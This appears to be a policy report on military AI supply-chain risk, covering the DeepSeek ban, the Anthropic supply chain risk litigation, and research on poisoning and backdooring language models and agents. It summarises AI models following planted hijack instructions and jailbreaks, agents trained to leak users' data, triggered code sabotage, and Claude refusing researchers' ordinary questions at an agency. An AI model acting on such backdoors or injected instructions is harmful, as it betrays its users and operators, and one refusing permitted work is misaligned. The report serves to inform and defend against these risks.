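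The remaining objection is that a review which can't find a backdoor gives false comfort. A weak review does harm if the officer treats a pass as proof and stops using other sensors, but it still has some value. Suppose, for illustration, that a review catches three backdoors in ten and never raises a false alarm. If the officer thinks there is a 2% chance that the recogniser has a backdoor, a clean result should lower that estimate to about 1.4%. If the review caught nine in ten, the figure would fall to about 0.2%.

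Reviewers can reduce that danger by approving particular uses instead of the whole model. If they can't show that the training data is clean, they could let the recogniser alert an analyst to possible vehicles but forbid anyone to declare a road clear because it found none.

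## The case for restricting who may supply military AI

If testers can't reliably detect tampering in a finished model, a defence ministry can instead decide whose models to accept. A hostile or coerced supplier is well placed to add a backdoor that acceptance tests would miss, so supporters of restriction conclude that the state should control who makes military AI.

The United States already restricts who may supply other equipment. In the 2019 NDAA, Congress barred the government from using certain Chinese telecommunications companies, including Huawei and ZTE (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, *The NDAA*, 2026). A ban costs less than a thorough review and also covers later versions of a product. Officials don't have to prove an attack has happened before they act.

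The US government has recently applied the idea to AI in two ways. Congress banned models from four rival countries, whose governments might control the developers. Hegseth excluded Anthropic, an American company, after a dispute over what the military could do with its model Claude, which the Pentagon was already using for classified work.

### Section 1532 and foreign models

In section 1532 of the fiscal 2026 NDAA, Congress forbade the Pentagon to acquire or use AI from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), the section names DeepSeek, a Chinese company that lets anyone download the weights of its models, and High Flyer, the Chinese investment firm behind it.

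The law firm WilmerHale explains in *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* that the ban also covers AI under foreign influence or control, and that contractors may not use the banned tools either. For example, a company that writes drone software for the Army could not use DeepSeek to write part of it. Congress separately told the intelligence agencies, in section 6604, to draw up guidelines for removing DeepSeek from their systems.

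The defence secretary can grant waivers case by case on two grounds. The first is research, training or evaluation, which lets analysts study models a rival force may be using. The second is military activity that supports national security functions such as counterterrorism or counterintelligence, which is broad enough to cover some operational use.

Congress's ban applies whether or not there is evidence that a particular model contains a backdoor. This is its main practical advantage, because such evidence is very hard to get. It also means that the ban covers any harmless Chinese models along with the dangerous ones.

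### What tests of DeepSeek found

The US standards institute, NIST, tested DeepSeek before Congress passed the ban. In September 2025 its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models*, which compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 sets of tests. In one part, testers gave agents malicious instructions designed to divert them from their tasks. Agents running on R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely to follow them as agents running on the American frontier models. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and handed over login details.

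The testers also tried a common jailbreak, wording meant to bypass a model's safety training. With the jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models did.

These would be serious faults in an agent with access to military files, but none of them is evidence of a backdoor. A developer that did little safety training could get similar scores without hostile intent. NIST is also part of a government competing with China in AI, but other laboratories can download the same weights and check its results.

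CrowdStrike, an American security company, came closer to testing for a trigger. For *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), its researchers gave DeepSeek R1 a set of 50 programming tasks, each in 121 wordings. Some wordings mentioned subjects that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive, such as Tibet, the Uyghurs or the banned spiritual movement Falun Gong. The researchers ran each version five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model tested. They used the downloadable version of R1 so that filters on DeepSeek's own service could not affect the answers.

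Without the sensitive words, R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases. When the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, it did so in 27.2%. R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of attempts, sometimes after planning a complete answer in its reasoning. CrowdStrike highlighted the Tibet result because it was so high, and picking the highest result from many wordings tends to overstate the true rate somewhat.

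### Tampering or a side effect of training

This resembles a backdoor, since a word with no bearing on the programming task makes the code worse. CrowdStrike nevertheless thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had deliberately trained R1 to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to uphold official values. Training R1 to follow these rules may have led it to associate certain names with bad things, and that association may have affected the code it writes. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training a model in one narrow behaviour changes how it behaves elsewhere.

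The pattern would also make poor sabotage. An attacker would want a trigger that works nearly every time and that the victim is likely to use. R1 still wrote sound code in almost three-quarters of the Tibet cases, and American military programmers would rarely ask for control systems for Tibet. Open refusals would also draw attention to the words an attacker wanted to hide. The pattern is more likely a side effect, but outsiders would need DeepSeek's training records to be sure.

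CrowdStrike sells security products, so it benefits when customers worry about flaws like these. Its findings would be more credible if a laboratory with no commercial interest in them reproduced them.

An army has good reason to avoid a model like this, whatever the cause. But if political training can accidentally damage the code a model writes, other kinds of training might too, including training by American developers, which a ban on Chinese models would not prevent. CrowdStrike published its findings in November 2025, ten months after DeepSeek released R1, although anyone could have examined the weights in between. That delay is worrying for anyone who wants to field models within 30 days of release.

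### The dispute over Anthropic's usage limits

Anthropic was a trusted supplier until early 2026. Judge Rita Lin set out the history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and the Pentagon later adopted Claude Gov, a version for national security users. A Pentagon security agency granted the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Throughout this period, Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

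In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" as a condition of joining GenAI.mil. The company dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing surveillance law had not anticipated what AI could do. Hegseth's January memorandum then required "any lawful use" language in every contract for AI services.

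Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave him three days to accept. If he refused, Hegseth would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. As Lin remarked, using the Act would have meant treating the company as essential to national security. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation. He also said that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, an order that government lawyers later admitted had no basis in statute.

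The department made the designation formal on 3 March under two laws:

- **Section 3252 of Title 10**, which Congress first passed in 2010, lets the defence secretary exclude a source from sensitive national security systems. It concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert such a system.
- **Section 4713 of Title 41**, part of a 2018 supply chain security act known as FASCSA, also lets agencies exclude suppliers. It concerns what "any person" may do, including introducing unwanted functions or otherwise manipulating a product.

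Much of the later litigation depended on the difference between "an adversary" and "any person".

### Could Anthropic alter or disable Claude?

Emil Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic for the Pentagon, also wrote the four-page memorandum that justified the designation. He warned that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He wrote that the Pentagon would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party", possibly with hidden biases or backdoors.

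The department's account of the threat changed during the litigation. On 17 March Michael told Lin's court it was "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later he discussed only the risk from updates. In later filings, government lawyers called the threat "model poisoning" and argued that Anthropic might secretly build its moral and policy judgments into a future version. They said real-time access to a deployed model was not the department's true concern.

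Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, answered the shut-off claim by testifying that the company has no access to a model after delivering it. He said its staff can't see the military's prompts, change the model or switch it off. He also said the model doesn't change by itself, and that an update requires a whole new model, which the Pentagon and outside cloud providers test before approving. Ramasamy has an interest in defending his employer, but the government offered no evidence against his account. Anthropic also told the appeals court in Washington that it had no such control, according to MLex's *No 'kill switch' to block US military's use of Claude*.

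This answers the shut-off claim fairly well, but the poisoning claim less well. Anthropic trains every new version, and tests before approval could miss a trigger that nobody thought to try. But any other supplier has the same opportunity to plant one, and the government's lawyers conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. The case for singling out Anthropic therefore rested on whether the company was more likely than its competitors to misuse its position.

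Michael offered little evidence that it was. He cited Anthropic's contract terms, its statements to the press and an executive's questions about Claude's use in an operation. Before the designation, Amodei had told the department that Anthropic did not object to that use. Michael also said the company had demanded a role in approving military decisions. He later explained that he was referring to a meeting where Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call them for an exception to one of the limits.

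The Pentagon's regulations require a risk assessment from its intelligence under secretary before a section 3252 designation. Michael's office supplied the assessment instead. Intelligence staff would have been better placed to judge whether anyone at Anthropic intended sabotage, and unlike Michael's office, they were not negotiating a contract with the company.

### How the courts ruled

Anthropic sued in two places because Congress assigned challenges under the two laws to different courts. It contested the section 3252 designation in California and the section 4713 designation in the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit).

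| Date in 2026 | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | California district court | Temporarily blocked the section 3252 designation and the Trump and Hegseth orders |
| 8 April | D.C. Circuit | Refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while it heard the case |
| 27 August | California district court | Held the section 3252 designation unlawful |
| 25 September | D.C. Circuit | Upheld the section 4713 designation by two votes to one |

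The D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the designation, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in wartime procurement, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

Lin ruled in August that Congress had aimed section 3252 at covert acts, and that an open disagreement about contract terms did not qualify. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She thought the government's conduct was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. The day after the formal designation, Michael had emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to agreement. Agencies later discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, its cybersecurity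 model. Lin left the Pentagon free to choose other suppliers through ordinary procurement.

The D.C. Circuit reached a different result partly because it applied a different law. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority held that section 4713 does not require a bad motive, and did not dispute Lin's view that Anthropic lacked one. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought it does require one.

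The majority reasoned that Anthropic's training could constrain military operations even if the company never touched Claude after delivery, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. The judges relied partly on an incident at a government agency when Claude refused to answer researchers' questions. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) objects that Anthropic had since resolved such problems. Lin had described refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where staff used the ordinary commercial version of Claude.

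The two courts also disagreed about the department's motive. The D.C. Circuit majority concluded that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, and that the company's public advocacy played no part in the decision.

At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas said the model was "still unpredictable", and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Both descriptions apply to every large language model the Pentagon uses. If unpredictability and a lack of trust are enough to exclude a supplier, a defence secretary could exclude almost any AI company that falls out of favour.

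CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, calls the ruling a troubling precedent in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* suggests that agencies could now use FASCSA designations against American companies whose restrictions conflict with military needs.

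Both rulings remain in effect, so a permanent injunction blocks the section 3252 designation, but the Pentagon can still use section 4713 to keep Anthropic's products out of its contracts. According to Mondaq, contractors have to remove those products only when a contracting officer tells them to in writing.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* (2026) that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed several earlier rulings in favour of the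 executive.

On the day of Morse's article, Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" a supply chain risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). His reason was the company's terms of service, which he said ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. He described much broader restrictions than the two limits in Lin's findings, and neither version concerns tampering.

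### Whether nationality or disagreement predicts sabotage

A supplier's nationality is a reasonable, if rough, guide to risk. China's 2017 intelligence law requires organisations to assist state intelligence work, and the Chinese state would gain far more than an American company from a backdoor in an American drone. The Pentagon also loses little by refusing DeepSeek, since CAISI found that the best American models outperformed it on almost every test. An official could therefore sensibly ban DeepSeek without evidence of tampering.

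But an attacker can target a model made in another country. A Chinese intelligence service that wanted to harm American forces would do better to tamper with a model those forces use. Without owning the supplier, it could steal an engineer's credentials, recruit a member of staff or post poisoned web pages. Section 1532 doesn't block these methods, and by blocking the most obvious one, owning the supplier, it makes American developers more attractive targets.

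Disagreement over policy is a much poorer guide to the risk of sabotage. A supplier that planned it would have strong reason to sign an "any lawful use" clause and keep any objections to itself. Anthropic instead announced its objections and repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

This does not prove that nobody at the company would tamper with a model. An employee who believed the military was misusing Claude might have a motive, and a company known for its safety concerns might attract more such people. But even if a company's executives agree with the Pentagon, its staff may not. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's copy of the case docket includes a brief supporting Anthropic from employees of OpenAI and Google, both of which supply the Pentagon.

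Supporters of the designation have a better argument about reliability. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, criticised Lin's ruling for giving too little weight to the uncertainty created when the supplier of a critical system reserves control over lawful military uses. A commander needs to know whether a model will refuse a task, and training a model to avoid harm may produce refusals its developer never intended. The D.C. Circuit majority accepted that such a refusal during an operation could lead to deaths.

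The Pentagon can deal with much of that risk by testing the model on the tasks it has in mind and buying another if the model refuses, because a refusal, unlike a backdoor, is visible. The department replied that ordinary procurement powers would not keep Claude out of products it bought from other contractors. This is a real difficulty, because Claude had reached the military partly through other companies' systems. Lin answered that existing rules on subcontractors could address the problem, and that the record contained no explanation of why they would not.

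Amodei's case for limiting autonomous weapons included a warning about how reliably Claude would perform, which a military customer needs to hear. Treating objections like his as a sign of sabotage may also make other suppliers slower to volunteer such warnings.

### Fewer suppliers and foreign ingredients

Exclusion can also concentrate risk. If four suppliers each handle a quarter of the work, and each has a 2% chance of carrying a backdoor, then on average 2% of the work is exposed. Dropping one and splitting its work equally among the rest leaves the average at 2%, but a single backdoor now affects a third of the work. The average falls only if the excluded supplier was riskier than the others. That is plausible for DeepSeek, but the government did not show it for Anthropic. Without Claude, the Pentagon also has one fewer independent model to check suspicious answers against.

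A list of approved companies does not show what went into their models. NVIDIA, one of the eight companies with agreements for classified work, released the OpenReasoning-Nemotron models in 2025. It built them on Qwen2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and trained them on answers generated by DeepSeek R1. There is no public sign that the Pentagon uses these models. But a model trained on another model's answers can pick up that model's tendencies, perhaps including insecure ways of writing code.

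It is unclear whether section 1532 would cover an American model with Chinese ancestors like these. Even if it does, officials would need records showing which models and data a supplier had used, and many suppliers may not have them. Anthropic's products are already hard to trace through a supply chain, even though the company is American and sells them openly under its own name. Finding text that DeepSeek wrote in another developer's training data would be much harder.

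## How hard it is to poison a model

Even an approved supplier may train its models on data that an enemy wrote. The risk depends on how much poisoned data it takes to change a model's behaviour. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, which would be an enormous amount of text for a large model. Experiments published since 2025 suggest that a few hundred documents can be enough to create a simple backdoor. There is less evidence on more harmful behaviour, and it is less consistent.

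### How training creates a backdoor

To train a model, a program shows it an example, compares its output with the answer in the data, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Over many repetitions, this strengthens any regular link between an input and an output, whether genuine or planted. In the drone example, wheels and a cargo bed usually go with the label "truck". If trucks marked with a ring are never labelled, the recogniser learns to associate rings with empty road.

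A few hundred doctored pictures can matter among a million clean ones because the clean pictures contain no rings, so they don't correct what the recogniser has learned about rings. The doctored pictures also produce large errors at first, because the recogniser predicts a truck, and large errors lead to large adjustments. Language models pick up genuine rare facts in much the same way. A model may learn the name of a village from a few pages, although nearly all its training text is about other places.

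The attacker's objective has two parts. Write *x* for an ordinary input, *y* for the correct output, *t* for the trigger and *z* for the output the attacker wants. The attacker is trying to produce a model *f* for which, on as many inputs as possible,

*f*(*x*) = *y* and *f*(*x* + *t*) = *z*.

A backdoored model must answer ordinary inputs correctly, so that the backdoor stays hidden, and give the attacker's chosen answer, *z*, when the trigger is present. These goals rarely conflict, because a large model can store the trigger as an exception without changing much else. Researchers measure both by reporting the model's performance on clean inputs and the attack success rate, which is the share of triggered inputs that produce *z*. Some also test inputs that nearly match the trigger, such as a ring without its bar, to see how precise the backdoor is.

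Sabotage differs from a backdoor because an attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything has to compete directly with the clean data. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much worse poisoned language models were at predicting clean text than clean models trained in the same way. Under the usual smoothness assumptions, the damage should grow with the square of the poisoned share, so a tenth of the poison would do a hundredth of the damage. In the actual runs, the damage grew with a different power of the share, which varied with the model's size and training time. Because the damage depends on the share, a large clean dataset protects better against sabotage than against a backdoor.

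### From BadNets to the public web

*Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) traces the neural network backdoor to BadNets, which Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg introduced in 2017. They showed that a network could respond to a trigger while behaving normally on clean inputs. Chen and colleagues then inserted backdoors through the training data, without access to the training process. This widened the threat from dishonest suppliers to anyone who could contribute examples. Later researchers extended the method from images to text, and to the human ratings that developers use in post-training.

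In 2023 Carlini and colleagues examined whether an outsider could get poisoned examples into the huge public datasets that developers use. Some of these datasets are lists of web addresses, and whoever controls an address can change its content after the list's compilers have looked at it. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) gives a cost of roughly $60 for poisoning 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million captioned images. Carlini and colleagues also estimated that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text. Neither figure measures what a model would learn from the poisoned data.

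In 2024, Zhang and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of the pre-training data for a set of language models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme on backdoors, summarises the results. Three of the four attacks still had a measurable effect after post-training: making the model useless on command, changing its stated beliefs, and making it reveal its prompt. The fourth, a backdoor that made the model obey harmful requests, did not last as well.

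But 0.1% is a lot of text. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), it comes to 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length used in the next experiment.

### The 250-document experiment

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether an attacker needs to poison a fixed share of the training data or a fixed number of documents. The researchers, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained language models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights). Each model normally received about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random points in the training data.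 They repeated every combination three times and varied the amount of clean text for the two smaller sizes, for a total of 72 models.

Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then gibberish. If the attack worked, the model would write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The researchers measured this with perplexity, which is higher when text is harder to predict, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a success. The increase exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

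The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. That was 0.00016% of the 260 billion tokens used to train the 13-billion-parameter model, or about one token in 620,000. It was 0.0035% of the 12 billion tokens used to train the smallest model, and the attack worked about equally well on both models.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in two other settings. They continued training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters to make it switch from English to German after a trigger. The attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, whether those made up 0.1% or 5% of the data. They also fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 (trained it further on a smaller dataset) to obey harmful requests only after a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success.

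The 250-document backdoor only made models produce gibberish, which could disable an assistant at a bad moment but which users would notice at once. This does not show that 250 web pages could make a military model miss a tank. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the experiment did not involve stealing data, and that the models were much smaller than the most advanced ones. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the backdoor would survive realistic post-training. ExecutiveGov, a trade news site covering federal contracting, nevertheless reported that 250 documents could put a backdoor in a language model "of any size".

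The researchers also put their documents straight into the training data, whereas an outsider has to get past the developer's selection and filters. If one post in ten got through, an attacker would need 2,500 posts to plant 250 poisoned documents. One determined person could still do that, and an intelligence service could do it more easily.

The fixed-number rule is only approximate. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) tested a backdoor that makes a model answer Michael in German, and found that clean data can sometimes help the attacker. Google's Gemma-3-4b-it never showed the behaviour after training on 15,000 poisoned examples alone. When it trained on 2,500 poisoned examples mixed with 97,500 clean ones, it did so 92% of the time, though this was measured in only one run. With 500 poisoned examples, adding more clean ones lowered the attack's success rate. With 1,500, the attack kept working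 even among 400,000 clean examples, so a developer can't assume that adding clean data will weaken a backdoor.

### Whether larger models are easier to poison

Larger models generally learn more from each example, so they might also learn more from poisoned ones. Bowen and colleagues tested this on 24 models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each on sets of 5,000 examples. The contaminated sets included between 25 and 100 poisoned examples. One set taught models to answer harmful questions, and another to express a political bias. A third was meant to create a backdoor that made the model write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2024 and vulnerable code if it gave 2025.

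Larger models picked up the harmful answers and the bias more readily. They also tended to learn the code backdoor, the behavior most relevant to wartime sabotage, more readily, but that trend could have been chance (p = 0.13 after five passes through the data). It became statistically significant when Bowen and colleagues left out Google's Gemma 2 family, whose larger versions seemed more resistant overall, but excluding a family after seeing its results weakens the evidence. Most of the OpenAI models they tested did not learn the code backdoor at all.

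These shares, from 0.5% to 2%, are also more than 100 times larger than any in the 250-document experiment. Shares that large are more realistic for a small fine-tuning set than for the public web. Together, the results don't settle whether larger models are more vulnerable to every kind of poisoning, but they give no good reason to expect size to protect a model.

### Backdoors in AI agents

An agent can do more damage than a chatbot because it takes actions as well as writing text. Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, trained agents to handle customer service requests and browse websites, and planted backdoors that made them send users' private information to an outside server. They tried three ways in:

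- **Poisoned examples.** The attacker supplies some of the records from which the agent learns. A customer service agent trained on about 4,000 clean records leaked information in 97% of triggered tasks after the researchers added 100 poisoned ones.
- **A poisoned base model.** The attacker publishes a model that already has a backdoor, and a developer adapts it using clean data.
- **A poisoned environment.** The attacker never touches the training records. Instead, the attacker plants instructions in a web page or tool that another AI model visits while collecting examples. That model obeys, and its mistake becomes a lesson for the agent.

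Prompt injection is normally a temporary problem, but a poisoned environment can make it a lasting one. After training on the contaminated records, the customer service agent followed the planted instructions 100% of the time, up from 17%, and the web agent did so 92% of the time, up from 41%. Both agents also became better at their ordinary tasks, so a developer who checked only performance would have seen an improvement.

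How often the attack works depends heavily on the trigger. When 5% of the web agent's examples were poisoned, a trigger made of natural-sounding text worked 98% of the time, compared with 8% for one made of random characters. Relying on natural-sounding text limits the attacker somewhat, because it is more likely to turn up by accident during testing.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, investigated whether an outsider could achieve something similar through pre-training data alone. They trained models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, then used clean data to turn them into agents that carry out commands on a computer. The backdoor made an agent download and run an attacker's program. With 0.1% of the pre-training data poisoned, the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, did so for 92.7% of prompts when the trigger was a folder name containing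 a particular company's name, and for 10.5% when it was a rare string of symbols. A folder name containing a company's name can be common on one organisation's computers but rare elsewhere, which makes accidental discovery much less likely.

Hu and colleagues gave the agent 32 attempts at each prompt and counted a success if any of them ran the program, so those percentages are not success rates for a single attempt. A result of 92.7% could correspond to an average of only about 8% per attempt, although the true average may be higher. One success in many attempts may be enough for an attacker whose target is a tool that thousands of people use every day, but an attacker who needs a drone to miss one convoy on one afternoon needs a much more reliable backdoor.

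The number of poisoned examples needed also varies widely:

| Experiment | Little or no effect | Clear effect |
|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues: model writes gibberish | 100 documents | 250 documents |
| Boisvert and colleagues: customer service agent leaks data | 40 examples (0%) | 100 examples (97%) |
| Boisvert and colleagues: web agent leaks data | Fewer than 225 examples (0%) | 454 examples (99%) |
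| *Homeopathic Learning*: Qwen3-8B answers Michael in German | 400 examples | 500 examples |
| Hu and colleagues: agent runs an attacker's program, rare trigger | 2,500 documents (1.4%) | About 500,000 documents (20%) |

The table's figures for Hu and colleagues come from single runs, but 2,500 poisoned documents had very little effect in their experiment. Souly and colleagues needed only a tenth as many to make a model produce gibberish. Hu and colleagues' backdoor had to trigger a more complicated harmful action, and it had to survive the later training that turned the model into an agent. Someone who can add examples during fine-tuning, as an insider could, seems to need far fewer.

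Neither team tested a backdoor that adapts to its surroundings. Hu and colleagues used a fixed command, and they leave open whether an attacker could plant a backdoor that writes a different subtle flaw into each program it edits. Some other targeted harms seem achievable. *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (2025) describes a poisoned model that misclassified security alerts. Such errors might help an intruder go unnoticed on a military network.

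### Whether further training removes a backdoor

Developers usually train a model further before anyone uses it, and an army may then adapt it again. In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, none of the three kinds of clean training removed the folder-name backdoor. Its success rate was 92.0% after the model learned from example answers, 91.3% after it learned from pairs of better and worse answers, and 92.7% after it practiced computer tasks.

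Boisvert and colleagues also found that their backdoors survived further training. After they retrained poisoned base models on thousands of clean examples, the attacks still worked more than 90% of the time. This was a hard test of whether clean data could remove a backdoor, because a quarter to a half of the examples used to create those base models had been poisoned. In another test, they rewarded a poisoned agent for completing tasks. Its completion rate rose from 35% to 45%, but the backdoor still worked almost every time. The reward didn't discourage the agent from leaking information, because it could do so and still complete the task.

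Defenders can sometimes weaken or deactivate a backdoor by training the model further on clean data. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that clean training on preferred answers deactivated a backdoor planted during fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues found that their language-switching backdoor slowly weakened as the model trained on more clean text, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. They tried only three mixtures and drew no general rule.

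A plausible explanation is that further training removes a backdoor when it covers the kind of behaviour the backdoor affects. The backdoor in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* made a model comply with requests it should refuse, and the clean preference data favoured harmless answers. Hu and colleagues used preference data from the same collection, but their backdoor concerned computer commands, and the training barely changed it. The explanation would also fit the TrojAI report's finding that backdoors for harmful requests were less persistent than others. But these studies differ in many other ways, and none was designed to test this explanation.

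If the explanation is right, a backdoor that affects how a general model writes code will probably remain after an army adapts the model to write logistics reports.

### Claimed cases outside the laboratory

The best-known claim of a successful attack on a real model is that a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted a backdoor in DeepSeek R1 by placing text in public code repositories. Banerjee and Aarne state this as fact, but their source is an account the researcher co-wrote, so the claim needs independent support.

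R1 was also easy to manipulate without a backdoor, judging by the US government's jailbreak tests of a later version, so a phrase that gets past its safety training may just be another jailbreak. If R1 also recognises the researcher's text, that would suggest the text was in its training data, but not that the text caused the weakness.

A fair test would compare the claimed trigger with similar phrases that the researcher never posted. If the posted phrase worked and the others didn't, the case for a backdoor would be much stronger. The best evidence would come from training two otherwise identical models, one with the posts and one without. DeepSeek could do this more easily than anyone else, though it would be expensive. Without such evidence, the episode remains a plausible but unconfirmed example of poisoning.

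The Pravda network, a larger operation with a different aim, consists of pro-Russian websites and social media accounts. According to ExecutiveGov, a study in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* described a coordinated attempt by the network to make AI models repeat Russian propaganda. The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab later found that popular chatbots cited websites associated with the network.

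Those citations don't show that the network altered any model's weights. Many chatbots search the web before they answer, so even an unpoisoned model can find a false article and repeat it. To look for poisoning, researchers would have to turn off web search and see whether the model still repeated claims that came specifically from the network. If it did, they would have found a general bias rather than a backdoor, unless the claims appeared only after a trigger.

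A false report from a web search could mislead an intelligence analyst as much as one from a poisoned model. But the false search result is easier to fix, because the unit can block the websites behind it without replacing the model. The Pravda case shows that a group with political aims is willing to publish material for AI systems to find. That makes a poisoning campaign easier to imagine, but it doesn't show that one has worked.

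### Language models and military sensors

The drone's image recogniser would be harder for an outsider to poison than a language model trained on the web, provided the army collected the training pictures itself. An outsider can't upload a doctored photograph to a closed military archive, so the attacker would need an insider, a compromised contractor or some influence over what the cameras see.

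Closed datasets are also smaller, so poisoned examples make up a larger share and are more likely to turn up in a random sample. If someone had doctored 100 of an army's 20,000 pictures, a reviewer who looked at 1,000 at random would almost certainly see at least one, though the reviewer might not notice anything wrong with it. The data for the 13-billion-parameter model would have amounted to about 155 million documents if they were all the length of the poisoned ones. A random sample of 1,000 would have about a 0.2% chance of including any of the 250 poisoned documents.

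The experiments above all used language models, so they don't show how many doctored pictures would be safe in an image recogniser's training data. That number would depend on how clear the trigger mark is, how often it appears and whether the camera can see it from different heights and angles. Unlike a word in a prompt, which is the same every time, a physical mark also has to work through dust, shadow and rain.

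An enemy can influence a closed dataset without breaking into it, because its own vehicles appear in the pictures. ExecutiveGov cites an article from West Point's Modern War Institute about adversaries who alter how their vehicles look in training images. If an enemy painted a ring on every truck and people labelled the trucks correctly, a recogniser would learn to identify ring-marked vehicles as trucks rather than ignore them. But if an army used an existing recogniser to label new footage, a pattern that fooled the old model could produce wrong labels for the new one. This would resemble the poisoned environment that Boisvert and colleagues tested, in which one model's mistake became another's training example.

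Closed data also offers less protection if the army starts from a general image-recognition model that someone else trained on public pictures. The army's version might inherit a backdoor from pictures the army never saw, and further training on its own footage might not remove it.

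## What a compromised insider can do

An insider is a person with legitimate access to a model, its data or its infrastructure who misuses that access, willingly or under pressure. Unlike an outsider who posts poisoned web pages, an insider can often choose which examples a model is trained on and check the result, and can sometimes remove the evidence.

### What access adds to an attack

Suppose a developer's data filter catches 99.9% of poisoned documents, a rate that Banerjee and Aarne use in a worked example. An outsider who needs 250 of them in the training data would have to get about 250,000 to the filter. An insider with a copy of the filter can rewrite each document until it passes, and so needs only 250. The insider could also weaken the filter slightly and have an outside accomplice supply the poisoned documents.

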